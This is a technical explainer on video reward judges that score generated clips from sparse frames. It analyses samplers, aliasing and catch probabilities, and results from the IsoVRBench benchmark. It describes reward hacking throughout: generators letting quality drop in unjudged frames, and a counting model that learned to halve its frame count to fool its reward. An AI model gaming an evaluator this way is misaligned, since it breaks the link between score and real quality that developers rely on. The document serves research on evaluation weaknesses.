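# Video judges that see only some of the frames: what they miss, and what generators trained on them learn

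## How a video judge becomes a training signal, and why it reads so few frames

A text-to-video generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a clip, usually a few seconds long. Developers first train it on a large collection of existing videos. Many then train it further, a step called post-training, so that its clips follow the prompt more closely, look better or move more naturally. Post-training requires a score for every clip the generator produces, and people cannot rate clips fast enough. Developers therefore use a second model as the judge. This is either a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, or a reward model built on one, which outputs a score directly.

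The judge rarely receives the whole clip. A rule called the sampler picks some of the frames, such as ten evenly spaced ones out of 81, and the judge scores the clip on those alone. If a clip flickers only between the sampled frames, it scores as well as the same clip without the flicker, and post-training reinforces both equally.

### One clip, from prompt to weight update

In *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) train the video generator HunyuanVideo-1.5 using Qwen3.5-9B, a general vision-language model whose weights stay fixed, as the judge. Before training, a language model breaks each prompt into five yes/no checks. For a prompt about a rapid zoom towards a red rose, the checks might include whether there is a rose, whether it is red and whether the camera moves in.

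The generator then makes four clips of 81 frames for that prompt. The sampler picks frames from each clip, and the judge receives them with the five questions. A clip's score is the average log-probability that the judge assigns to the correct answers, so a clip scores well when the judge is confident that each requirement is met. The training algorithm compares the four scores and changes the generator's weights so that clips like the higher-scoring ones become more likely.

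The generator in such a loop is a diffusion model or its close relative, a flow-matching model. A diffusion model learns by repairing damage. Training takes a real video $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ grows, so that later steps contain more noise and less video. The network learns to predict the noise. To generate a clip, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, over 20 steps in Wang and colleagues' training runs.

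Most of this happens in a compressed space. An encoder turns video into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. *Euphonium* (2026) gives the example of 8×8×4 compression, which is eightfold in height and width and fourfold in time. At that rate, each latent step covers about four frames, and an 81-frame clip has about twenty latent steps. According to *ChopGrad* (2026), a group of frames in popular decoders affects only other groups close to it in time. The generator sets the latent steps, and the decoder produces frame 37, for example, and its neighbours from one step and those nearby, so the generator can't control frame 37 separately.

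### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge is an image scorer that rates one frame at a time. Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues (2024), in *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients*, trained several video generators this way, with scorers for aesthetic appeal and for the match between image and text. The reward for a clip with frames $i_0, i_1, \dots$ and prompt $c$ is a plain sum,

$$R = \sum_k g(i_k, c),$$

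and a sum comes out the same in any order. Shuffle the frames and the reward does not move. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw the danger themselves: such an objective could push a generator towards identical frames, or towards frames that do not fit together. They did not find this in their experiments and thought that the generator's original training held it in check. Image scorers remain in use, though often in company. The reward in *RAVEN* (2026) combines two of them, one for aesthetics and one for technical distortion, with a model that reads several frames together.

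That model is VideoReward, an example of a reward model trained on human video preferences. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, built it from 108,000 clips by 12 generators. Annotators compared the clips in 182,000 pairs and recorded which was better, or a tie, on visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. Training then adjusts a small vision-language model until its scores reproduce those choices. In the basic version of the method, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer clip A to clip B is

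$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues used an extension that also models ties. VideoReward gives each clip three separate scores, one per quality.

A general vision-language model can also judge videos with a prompt and no special training, as Qwen3.5-9B does for the rose. In *IsoVRBench*, a benchmark for video judges, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B grade clips with a digit from 0 to 9. On a sample of pairs, the digit that Qwen3-VL printed was the same for both clips about half the time. Averaging all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, brought ties below 1%. Ties matter for training because a generator can't learn from a judge that gives every clip the same grade.

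The categories of preference-trained and prompted judges overlap. UnifiedReward, for instance, was trained on preferences but gives its verdict in words.

### From score to weights

There are two main ways to turn the score into a change in the generator.

Back-propagation treats generator, decoder and judge as one long differentiable function. With $z$ for the latent, $v$ for the decoded frames and $\theta$ for the generator's weights, the chain rule gives

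$$\nabla_\theta R = \frac{\partial R}{\partial v}\cdot\frac{\partial v}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}.$$

The factor $\partial R/\partial v$ gives, for every pixel of every judged frame, the direction in which a small change would raise the score. It is zero for pixels in unjudged frames. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that training on this per-pixel feedback needed far fewer scored clips than methods that use only the score. It also takes a lot of memory, because the GPU has to hold the intermediate results of the judge, the decoder and the denoising steps until the gradient has passed back through them. Most implementations therefore stop the gradient early. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), passing it back through the last four denoising steps instead of only the last one raised peak memory from 56 to 75 GB and the overall benchmark score from 53.16 to 55.38.

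Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, needs no gradient from the judge. The generator makes a group of clips for the same prompt, the judge scores each of them, and the algorithm computes how far each score lies from the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

If four clips score 6, 7, 7 and 8, their advantages $A_i$ are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training raises the probability of the denoising path that led to the last clip and lowers that of the path that led to the first, with a limit on the size of each update. The two middle clips contribute nothing. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) explains that flow-matching models normally follow a fixed path from a given noise sample to a finished clip. Flow-GRPO, the first method of this kind for visual generators, adds randomness along the way so that there are alternative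 paths to compare.

Only the score matters, so any judge will do, including a commercial model that returns only text. But the feedback is much coarser. Ordinary video GRPO applies one advantage to every latent step of a clip, a weakness that the token-level method of Wang and colleagues tries to fix. Frames the judge never saw therefore get the same reward or penalty as the frames it scored. Training this way also takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues drew on 12,303 prompts, made eight 121-frame clips for each prompt they sampled, and used 128 H200 GPUs per run. As is common, they also penalized the generator for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

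Direct preference optimisation, a relative of the group method, uses pairs of clips in which one is preferred over the other. When a judge supplies the preferences, everything said here about judged frames also applies to this method.

### Reward hacking, and three defects to watch for

The precaution is there to prevent reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Reward hacking requires no cunning, because optimisation pursues a higher score even when that doesn't improve quality.

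In Liu and colleagues' work on VideoReward, one version of preference training produced a generator whose clips beat the original's on motion in 91% of comparisons and on visual quality in 88%, as judged by VideoReward. But they won only 28% on match to the prompt, and the total score on VBench, a separate automatic benchmark, fell from 83.19 to 80.90. A different penalty setting avoided the problem. Liu and colleagues also warn that VideoReward can keep giving high scores while people see a marked drop in quality, which they attribute to the reward being differentiable. That can only be part of the explanation, because GRPO never uses the judge's gradient, and the survey by Liu, He and Li still has a whole category for methods that reduce reward hacking.

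Sampling frames gives a generator another way to exploit the judge, because quality can fall in the unjudged frames without lowering the score. Three defects are the most likely to go undetected there.

- **Flicker** is brightness, colour or texture that changes from frame to frame without a cause in the scene. A plain wall behind a speaker turns lighter and darker on alternate frames although the lamp is steady.
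- **Identity drift** is a person or object becoming a different one within the clip. A cyclist's face changes little by little until, three seconds later, another man is riding the bicycle.
- An **implausible transition** is a change between nearby frames that no physical motion could produce. A cup stands at the left edge of a table in one frame and at the right edge in the next, a sixteenth of a second later.

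Every picture of the wall, the cyclist and the cup could pass as a good photograph, so an image scorer that rated all 81 frames one by one might still miss all three faults. A judge that reads frames together could in principle notice them, if it receives the frames that show the change.

### What a frame costs

A vision-language model converts each image into many tokens, the same units in which it processes text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) put one frame at roughly 500 tokens in *VR-Thinker*, which presents a judge that can call up more frames while it reasons. Its default of eight frames takes about 4,000 tokens, some ten times as many as a typical passage of the judge's own reasoning. According to the paper, the number of tokens per frame forces reward models to drop frames, which loses fine detail.

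At the same rate, all 81 frames of a five-second clip would cost 40,500 tokens. GRPO multiplies the bill by the size of the group:

| Frames read | Tokens for one clip | Tokens for a group of eight clips |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4,000 | 32,000 |
| 32 | 16,000 | 128,000 |
| 81 | 40,500 | 324,000 |
| 121 | 60,500 | 484,000 |

These figures are rough, because smaller images need fewer tokens and models differ in how they encode video. Token counts also understate the growth in computation. A standard attention layer compares every token with every other, so ten times the tokens means about a hundred times as many comparisons.

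Some judges fail well before 81 frames. When Li and colleagues gave a range of judges more and more frames, VideoReward had to stop at 32 because 48 exceeded the memory of an 80 GB GPU, even with one clip at a time. LiFT, an older judge, has room for only 4,096 tokens. Beyond 16 frames, the images pushed the prompt out of that space, and LiFT gave every clip the top score. VideoScore2 also stopped at 16 because with more frames it repeated a closing tag on half the clips until it ran out of tokens, without producing a score.

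These limits apply only to particular models and set-ups. VideoScore, in the same benchmark, reads 48 frames by default. A judge with a long enough context could read all 81 frames using about ten times as many tokens as it would for eight, which may be reasonable for grading a few hundred finished clips. In post-training, however, the judge has to grade every clip in every group, so the saving from sampling frames is hard to give up. Liu and colleagues found that more frames and higher resolution generally improved VideoReward, but they still settled on two frames per second.

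Back-propagation limits the number of frames further, and the decoder is often the bottleneck. *DOLLAR* (2024) reported that a forward pass through an image scorer takes about 6 GB for a small 128-frame clip, before any gradients, and that the backward pass could be too large even for a subset of the frames. Prabhudesai and colleagues decoded and scored only a random selection of frames to save memory. Memory is still a limit on newer hardware. In *FewStepRL* (2026), decoding two frames together with gradients needed 126.1 GB on a 144 GB card that already had 25.6 GB in use. Moving intermediate results off the GPU made the joint decode fit, but each iteration then took 189 seconds. The runs instead decoded each frame separately, which turned the gradient 79.2 degrees away from that of the joint decode, not far from the 90 degrees that would make the two unrelated. According to *Video Generation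 Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025), ContentV optimised only the first frame of each clip.

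## Which frames a judge receives, and what they cannot show

Judges differ widely in how many frames they receive. For IsoVRBench, Li and colleagues ran every judge at its default setting on clips of 81 frames, which last about 5.1 seconds at 16 frames per second. The reward models received between 6 and 48 frames from each clip. The two general models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, received eight evenly spaced frames.

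| Judge | Frames read | Share of the clip | Longest unread stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 6 | 7% | 15 frames (0.94 s) |
| LiFT, UnifiedReward (two versions), GPT-4.1, Qwen3-VL-8B | 8 | 10% | 11 frames (0.69 s) |
| VideoReward, VideoScore2 | 10 | 12% | 8 frames (0.50 s) |
| VisionReward | 24 | 30% | 3 frames (0.19 s) |
| VideoScore (two versions) | 48 | 59% | 1 frame (0.06 s) |

The last column is calculated by assuming that every judge spaces its frames evenly and includes both ends of the clip. On that assumption, half a second of ruined video fits between two of VideoReward's frames. VideoScore's frames leave almost no room for unseen damage, yet it does worse than VideoReward on the benchmark's motion faults, so the number of frames can't fully explain how well a judge detects them.

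### How samplers pick frames

The simplest sampler spreads a fixed number of frames evenly from the first to the last. Number the frames of a clip from 0 to $T-1$. With a budget of $n$ frames, the sampler takes the positions

$$p_i = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{i\,(T-1)}{n-1}\right), \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, n-1.$$

For ten frames out of 81, the ideal spacing is 8.89 frames. Rounding to whole frames gives 0, 9, 18, 27, 36, 44, 53, 62, 71 and 80, which are nine frames apart except for one gap of eight in the middle. Alibaba Wan Team's *qwen vl utils*, code that loads videos for the Qwen family of vision-language models, rounds this way. PyTorch's function for the same job drops the decimals instead, giving 0, 8, 17, 26, 35, 44, 53, 62, 71 and 80.

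Other samplers fix the number of frames per second. One loader in vLLM, a software library for running large models, samples 2 frames per second unless the user changes the rate. At that default rate, it reads every eighth frame of an 81-frame, 16 fps clip, from frame 0 to frame 72, and never reads the last eight frames. The advantage of a fixed rate is that motion at a given speed looks the same in a long clip as in a short one.

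A setting of "2 frames per second" doesn't always mean a stride of eight. Qwen's loader multiplies the clip's length by the rate, rounds the result from 10.125 to ten, and spaces ten frames evenly. VideoReward samples at 2 frames per second and would read ten frames under either rule, so the count in the table doesn't show which ten it reads. The evenly spaced frames are more likely, because its backbone is Qwen2-VL. Caps on the number of frames can also override the stated rate. An example configuration in *Multimodal Data Processing*, from the documentation of the training framework VeOmni, sets a rate of 2 frames per second but a maximum of 16 frames, which a clip reaches after eight seconds.

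A sampler can also choose frames partly at random. Code that HPC-AI Tech published with its open video generator Open-Sora divides a clip into equal intervals and takes one random frame from each. That code is for captioning, but InstructVideo, an early method for post-training video generators, picked the frames to be judged in the same way. The frames still cover the whole clip, but their positions change with each draw. Prabhudesai and colleagues drew frames at random without dividing the clip into intervals.

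Finally, a sampler can concentrate on one part of the clip. Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) use three samplers in *WORLDJEN*, a benchmark in which Gemini 3 Flash grades clips on 16 aspects of quality, and choose among them by what the judge has to assess. The judge receives 32 frames spread over the clip to assess composition, lighting and agreement with the prompt, and 16 to assess the consistency of people, objects and scenes. It receives only every fifth frame of the first 60, or about twelve frames, to assess flicker, smoothness of motion, physics and human bodies. The researchers' reason for this is that physical and motion faults are most apparent at the start of an action, before the generator's output becomes self-consistent.

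They do not test that reason in their description of the sampler, and the frame positions count against it. In an 81-frame clip, the 16-frame sampler takes positions 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 75. The flicker sampler takes the same positions but stops at 55, so it is no denser than the sampler for identity and leaves the last 25 frames unread. It is denser than the 32-frame sampler only in clips of more than 160 frames, where it misses a larger part of the clip. At 30 frames per second, the first 60 frames last two seconds, so flicker in the last six seconds of an eight-second clip can't affect the flicker grade. Inbasekar and colleagues report that the judge ranked six generators in the same order as human annotators, but that ranking averages many aspects of quality, so it could be right even if the flicker grades were poor.

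### Why two different clips can get the same score

Let $v$ be a clip, $c$ its prompt and $S$ the set of judged positions, and write $v_S$ for the frames of $v$ at those positions. The judge computes

$$r(v, c) = f(v_S, c).$$

If a second clip $w$ has the same prompt and $v_i = w_i$ for every $i$ in $S$, then $v_S = w_S$ and $r(v,c) = r(w,c)$, whatever the two clips contain elsewhere. A flawless clip therefore gets the same score as one that matches it on the judged frames but turns black between every pair of them.

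The argument holds for any $f$. A larger judge, a more careful prompt or more human preference data changes $f$ but not $v_S$. *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (2026) makes the same point about systems that answer questions about videos, where the model cannot recover a critical frame once the sampler has missed it.

A judge that answers with some randomness, as Gemini does in WorldJen, gives the two clips the same distribution of scores rather than the same score every time. If the frames are sampled at random, the clips get equal scores only when the sample includes none of the frames in which they differ. If the sampler examines the whole clip before choosing frames, it may pick different positions in $v$ and $w$, and then the argument doesn't apply.

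One intervention in IsoVRBench comes close to producing such a pair of clips. Li and colleagues keep 8 or 12 frames of a clip as fixed points and have the same generator fill in new motion between them. The two versions can differ everywhere except at the fixed points, so a judge that read only those frames would have to score both versions equally. The fixed points are randomly spaced, so a judge that samples frames on an ordinary grid will usually see some altered frames as well.

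Instructions to the judge can't make up for missing frames. The grading prompt in *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026), a paper on generated videos of robot arms, forbids identical scores for two similar videos unless they match frame by frame. The judge receives only sparse frames, so it cannot check this. The paper acknowledges that sparse frames can miss brief errors, especially in longer episodes.

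The same reasoning applies to detail lost when the loader shrinks a frame. Qwen's loader and VeOmni can both divide a total pixel budget among the frames, so beyond a certain number of frames, each extra one makes them all smaller. The measuring tools in VBench, an older benchmark, shrink frames to 224 by 224 pixels. Inbasekar and colleagues argue that this averages away subtle changes in a subject and fine temporal faults.

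### How often a fault lands on a judged frame

If one of the 81 frames is faulty, and it is equally likely to be any of them, a judge that sees ten frames has a 10/81 (12.3%) chance of seeing the faulty one. This probability is the same however the sampler chooses the ten frames.

Longer faults are more realistic, because one latent step of a typical generator covers about four frames and damage to it tends to show in all of them. A four-frame fault can start at any of 78 positions, from 0 to 77. It touches judged frame $p$ if it starts at $p-3$, $p-2$, $p-1$ or $p$. With the rounded grid, each of the eight inner judged frames accounts for four starting positions, and the two at the ends account for one each:

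$$\frac{8 \times 4 + 1 + 1}{78} = \frac{34}{78} \approx 43.6\%.$$

For ten frames drawn at random from the whole clip, the chance of missing all four faulty frames is the chance that every draw falls among the other 77, which leaves

$$1 - \frac{71 \cdot 70 \cdot 69 \cdot 68}{81 \cdot 80 \cdot 79 \cdot 78} \approx 41.6\%.$$

| How the sampler picks ten frames | One-frame fault | Four-frame fault |
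|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced, rounded | 12.3% | 43.6% |
| Fixed stride of eight | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| One random frame from each of ten intervals | 12.3% | 47.7% |
| Ten random frames | 12.3% | 41.6% |

The differences are small and have simple causes. Random frames sometimes fall next to each other and cover the same fault twice. The rounded grid puts two of its ten frames at the ends of the clip, where each can catch only faults on one side of it.

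An average over random fault positions doesn't show whether the judge misses the same positions every time, which matters more when it scores thousands of clips. With the rounded grid, the judge always catches faults at 34 of the 78 starting positions and never at the other 44. If a generator tends to spoil frames 38 to 41, the judge misses that fault every time, because the grid includes frames 36 and 44 but none between them. Ten random frames, drawn afresh for each clip, would include at least one of the spoiled frames in 42% of clips, and the chance of missing the fault in ten clips in a row is about 0.5%.

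Shifting the sampling grid also changes which frames the judge misses. *PAS* (2025), a paper on how video language models encode time, cites earlier work on action recognition in which a lower frame rate or a shifted sampling window could reverse a model's answer in borderline cases. The input changes in the same way when a judge grades generated clips, though the task is different.

A judge can miss a fault even on a frame it receives, so these percentages are upper limits on how often it detects faults that lie wholly inside the affected frames.

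### Aliasing: when fast flicker looks slow or disappears

In old films, the wheels of a moving wagon sometimes seem to stand still or turn backwards. The camera takes each picture after the wheel has made nearly a whole number of turns, so the spokes appear in nearly the same place. Similarly, if a sampler picks frames that are nearly a whole number of flicker cycles apart, the flicker can seem slower or disappear.

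Suppose that every even-numbered frame of a clip is bright and every odd-numbered frame is dark. At 16 frames per second this is a harsh flicker of eight cycles per second, and nobody watching the clip could miss it. With B for bright and D for dark, the samplers deliver the following:

| Sampler | Judged frames | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced, rounded | 0, 9, 18, 27, 36, 44, 53, 62, 71, 80 | B D B D B B D B D B |
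| Evenly spaced, decimals dropped | 0, 8, 17, 26, 35, 44, 53, 62, 71, 80 | B B D B D B D B D B |
| Fixed stride of eight | 0, 8, 16, 24, 32, 40, 48, 56, 64, 72 | B B B B B B B B B B |
| Every fifth frame of the first 60 | 0, 5, 10, … 55 | B D B D B D B D B D B D |

With a stride of eight, the ten judged frames are identical to those of a steadily lit clip, so the judge has to score the two clips equally. The rounded grid includes only four of the forty dark frames in the five-second clip. A judge could take these for a lamp that someone dims about once a second, or it could suspect flicker and lower the grade. In either case, it can't tell how fast the brightness changes.

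If a change repeats $f$ times per second and the sampler reads $f_s$ frames per second, the judged frames show a change of frequency

$$f_{\text{seen}} = |f - k f_s|,$$

where $k$ is the whole number that makes the result smallest. A stride of eight gives $f_s = 2$, and $8 - 4 \times 2 = 0$. The rounded grid has an average rate of 1.8 frames per second, and $8 - 4 \times 1.8 = 0.8$, which matches the four dark spells in five seconds.

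Sampled frames can reproduce a changing signal only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. *EchoPrune* (2026) explains this result from sampling theory in its discussion of video language models. A judge that reads 2 frames per second can therefore follow changes of up to about one cycle per second, and flicker from frame to frame is much faster than that.

The stride determines which flicker vanishes completely. With a stride of eight, any pattern that repeats every two, four or eight frames looks constant. A stride of nine hides patterns that repeat every three or nine frames, and WorldJen's stride of five hides those that repeat every five. If a sampler takes a fixed 2 frames per second, its stride depends on the generator's frame rate. The stride is 12 in a 24 fps clip, which hides flicker that repeats every two frames, and 15 in a 30 fps clip, which doesn't.

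Sampling frames at random positions makes this kind of flicker much harder to miss. If the sampler draws ten frames at random from the alternating clip, the chance that all ten are bright is about 0.06%. Real flicker is also seldom so regular. When brightness varies without a fixed period, the judged frames will usually show some unevenness at any stride, although they still won't show how quickly the brightness changes. Flicker disappears completely only when it has a steady rhythm that fits the stride.

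### Faults inside a frame and faults between frames

Some faults are visible in a single frame, such as a hand with seven fingers or a completely black picture. A judge needs only one frame that shows the fault to detect it, so the catch probabilities above apply. *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* lists several short-lived anomalies in existing videos, including saturated flashes, small picture-in-picture errors, and inserted frames whose colours match the surrounding shot. An inserted frame of this last kind can look fine alone and is wrong only because of what comes before and after it.

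Flicker, jumps and sudden changes of identity are the same kind of fault as that inserted frame. The judge needs at least two frames to notice them, and the two must be close together if the fault is fast. An 81-frame clip has 80 pairs of adjacent frames, and evenly spaced samples of 6, 8, 10 or 24 frames contain none of those pairs. VideoScore reads 59% of the frames, but if they are evenly spaced, they include only 14 of the 80 pairs. PickScore rates each frame by itself, so it couldn't compare adjacent frames even if it received them.

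Li and colleagues showed the difference clearly in a small test with human raters, who were bothered by something in the moving clips that was hardly present in the stills. The raters compared the original clips with the versions that had new motion between fixed points and judged which had the better visual quality. When they watched the videos and had a preference, they chose the original in 17 of 20 cases. When they compared single frames from the same pairs, they preferred the original in none of 17. In a further check of 45 pairs, raters compared the two frames that differed most. They called 41 of these equal, and the other four split three to one.

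Sparse frames can still show that something has changed. Suppose the cup jumps to the right side of the table between frames 20 and 21 and stays there. The judge sees it on the left in frame 18 and on the right in frame 27. Those frames are more than half a second apart, long enough for somebody to have pushed the cup across, so the judge can't rule out ordinary motion. If the cup jumps to the right and back again before frame 27, the judge sees it on the left in both frames and can't tell that it moved.

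Sparse frames may even be an advantage for catching slow identity drift. The cyclist's slowly changing face looks almost the same in frames 40 and 41, but the faces in frames 0 and 80 look like two different people. Inbasekar and colleagues consider 16 frames enough to catch drift in people and surroundings, which is reasonable for a change that builds up over the clip and lasts, but less safe for a face that turns into someone else's for a quarter of a second and then changes back.

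### What happens when a model gets more frames per second

Counting repeated movements is a good test of these limits because a model that misses repetitions gives the wrong number. For their benchmark PushupBench, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your VLM is not good at counting pushups*, collected 446 exercise clips averaging 36.7 seconds and asked models to count the repetitions in each. They tested Gemini 3 Flash at four sampling rates.

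| Frames per second | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count correct | 17.4% | 36.8% | 42.1% | 40.5% |
| Average error (repetitions) | 5.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| $R^2$ | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

$R^2$ measures how closely the answers follow the true counts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the average. Going from 1 to 2 frames per second more than doubled the share of exact answers with no change to the model. The paper attributes this to the sampling limit. A video with $N$ repetitions needs at least $2N$ frames, and more videos fall short of that at lower rates.

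The slight decline at 10 frames per second deserves less weight, because the 5 and 10 fps runs may have used practically the same frames. The benchmark's general procedure limits a clip to 112 frames, which covers 22.4 seconds at 5 fps, and nearly all the clips are longer than that. If the limit applied here, the difference between the runs is noise. Otherwise, the extra frames made counting slightly worse.

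The sampling rate was also a problem when the same researchers trained a small Qwen model to count repetitions. In 46.4% of the clips from one source, a repetition lasted less than three frames at 5 frames per second. They removed that source, along with all remaining clips whose correct answer was ten. This cut the training set from 968 clips to 391, but the share of exactly correct counts rose from 5.9% to 14.5%. They made both changes together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing the fast clips.

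In an earlier attempt, the model received exactly two frames per repetition, the theoretical minimum. The training reward rose while the benchmark score stayed flat, because the model had learned to halve the number of frames it received and give that as its answer. Sampling at a fixed 5 frames per second removed that shortcut.

Models also struggle with events faster than exercise movements. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) tested Gemini on blinking lights and bouncing balls. In the paper's examples of failure at 1.5 events per second and above, Gemini reported fewer than 60% of the events. It also reported nonexistent collisions during smooth motion. *VLMs are Good Teachers for Video Reasoning via Adaptive Test-Time Optimization* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge generated video and steer the generator with its feedback. Halving the judge's frames from 24 to 12 made the generator's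 results worse.

Adding more frames stops helping fairly soon, however. *Moment-Video* (2026) tested four models on events that last only a moment. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 26.9% correct at 1 frame per second to 38.3% at 5, then fell to 36.6% at 16. Qwen3.5-27B gained only 1.6 percentage points over the whole range.

*Time Blindness* (2025), an older and more extreme test, uses videos whose content is visible only in the change from frame to frame. GPT-4o and three Qwen models scored 0% at every rate from 1 to 30 frames per second. Three human participants could do the task, and got gradually worse as the rate fell. These models are well behind current ones, but missing frames can't explain their failure at 30 frames per second.

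*Moment-Video* separates the two causes more directly. For 300 questions, two annotators judged whether the frames that the open-weight models had received at 8 frames per second were enough to answer. The frames were enough for 278 to 291 of the questions, depending on the model, and the models answered 21% to 32% of those questions correctly.

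## What judges miss when defects are planted

The surest way to learn whether a judge notices a fault is to add one to a clip and see whether the score falls. Li and colleagues built IsoVRBench, the benchmark behind the default frame counts above, from such planted defects. They start with a clip, called the anchor, from the generator Wan2.2-T2V-A14B and change only one property of it. The anchor is better by construction, so a judge that doesn't score it higher than the altered clip has missed the fault.

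Human preference data can't isolate a fault in this way. The two clips in a pair usually come from different generators and differ in many respects, so a judge can do well just by recognising the better generator. To measure this shortcut, Li and colleagues predicted people's choices in three preference benchmarks using only the identities of the two generators. They were right on 74.1% to 78.2% of the pairs. VideoReward, which looks at the video, was right on 73.2%, 69.9% and 50.6%.

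### How IsoVRBench is built

The benchmark alters or replaces the anchor in eight ways, called interventions, with 1,000 pairs for each. The last two columns give the percentage of pairs in which people and the best of the eleven judges preferred the anchor.

| Intervention | What differs from the anchor | People | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Shuffle | Six segments of the clip in a new order | 100 | 60.8 |
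| Frame Hold | 8 to 12 frames, each repeated until the next | 93 | 71.6 |
| Motion Re-gen | New motion between 8 or 12 original frames | 100 | 84.7 |
| Attribute Edit | One detail of the prompt changed or removed | 98 | 78.9 |
| Reduced Steps | 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | 84 | 80.5 |
| Aligned Weak Gen | A smaller generator continues the first frame | 98 | 76.3 |
| Weak Gen (5B) | A smaller generator renders the prompt | 98 | 89.6 |
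| Weakest Gen (1.3B) | A still smaller generator renders the prompt | 100 | 81.6 |

Guessing would give 50%. The judges are nine reward models and two general vision-language models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, which were given a grading prompt. Where a reward model gives several scores, Li and colleagues used the one that matches the planted defect, so VideoReward's results in the first three rows come from its motion score.

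No person labelled the 8,000 pairs. Human raters checked only that the defects were visible, on 45 pairs per intervention, and they could call a pair a tie. They agreed with the construction in 347 of these 360 cases. The samples are small, so the 93% agreement on Frame Hold is only three pairs short of 100%. The raters also saw eight pairs per intervention with the same clip on both sides, and they correctly called all 64 ties.

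The strength of a planted defect affects how often judges catch it. When Li and colleagues made a fault milder by rendering clips with 16 denoising steps instead of 8, accuracy fell by 7.4 to 14.2 points for eight of the nine reward models. The reported accuracies therefore apply to faults of the strength tested, and more judges would probably miss a fainter stutter. None of the eight interventions makes the brightness flicker or turns one person into another, though these are two of the defects that matter most in frames the judge doesn't see.

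### Three motion defects

The next table gives every judge's accuracy on the three interventions that damage motion. Li and colleagues count a tie as an error because the judge has failed to rank two clips that people can tell apart. The figures in brackets exclude ties. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B rarely produce ties under the benchmark's scoring method.

| Judge | Frames read | Motion Re-gen | Frame Hold | Temporal Shuffle |
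|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 6 | 68.3 (68.3) | 54.2 (54.2) | 45.0 (45.0) |
| GPT-4.1 | 8 | 57.5 | 64.7 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8 | 64.8 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 8 | 56.8 (57.4) | 54.3 (54.6) | 52.6 (53.1) |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 8 | 54.3 (55.2) | 49.5 (51.8) | 47.7 (48.5) |
| LiFT | 8 | 18.0 (67.2) | 8.9 (43.4) | 11.9 (43.0) |
| VideoReward | 10 | 84.7 (84.9) | 71.6 (71.9) | 60.8 (61.0) |
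| VideoScore2 | 10 | 42.2 (59.4) | 35.9 (54.3) | 38.2 (54.0) |
| VisionReward | 24 | 45.0 (67.0) | 31.7 (56.9) | 27.7 (47.4) |
| VideoScore v1 | 48 | 75.2 (81.2) | 39.8 (48.8) | 49.5 (55.6) |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 48 | 64.7 (69.7) | 34.9 (39.9) | 54.2 (57.9) |
| People | all | 100 | 93 | 100 |

The coarser judges' accuracy depends on how ties are counted. On Motion Re-gen, VisionReward tied on about a third of the pairs and chose the undamaged anchor in two thirds of the others. Its score of 45.0% counts ties as misses, so it doesn't indicate a preference for the damaged clips. LiFT gives 40% of all clips the same score of 0.9. Counting ties as misses is more relevant for post-training, where ties are useless.

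In Motion Re-gen, described earlier, a judge that read only the original frames (the keyframes) would have to score both clips equally. Its accuracy would be 0% if ties count as errors. But Li and colleagues spaced the keyframes at random, so a judge that reads ten evenly spaced frames would receive only about one to three keyframes on average, depending on whether the clip's first and last frames are keyframes. The other frames come from the regenerated stretches. Motion Re-gen therefore shows how judges respond to bad motion when they receive some frames from it, which is an easier test than one where they receive none.

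This column needs careful reading because PickScore scored 68.3%, higher than both GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, even though it rates each frame separately and can't detect motion. The regenerated frames must therefore differ from the originals as still pictures, in some way that affects PickScore's ratings. People didn't see this difference in the check described earlier, where raters preferred the original videos but not the original stills. One possible cause is that Li and colleagues rendered the new stretches with 30 denoising steps and the anchors with 50. Some of VideoReward's 84.7% may also come from the look of individual frames.

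**Frame Hold** avoids that problem, because every picture in the damaged clip comes from the anchor. PickScore duly falls to 54.2%. Suppose that the damaged clip keeps frames 0, 9, 18 and so on up to 72, and shows each of them for nine frames. Anyone watching would see the picture freeze and jump about twice a second. A judge that reads ten evenly spaced frames receives these pictures:

| Clip | Original frames that the judge receives |
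|---|---|
| Anchor | 0, 9, 18, 27, 36, 44, 53, 62, 71, 80 |
| Stuttering clip | 0, 9, 18, 27, 36, 36, 45, 54, 63, 72 |

The only clear sign of the stutter is one repeated frame in the middle. Otherwise, the stuttering clip looks like smooth movement that ends half a second early.

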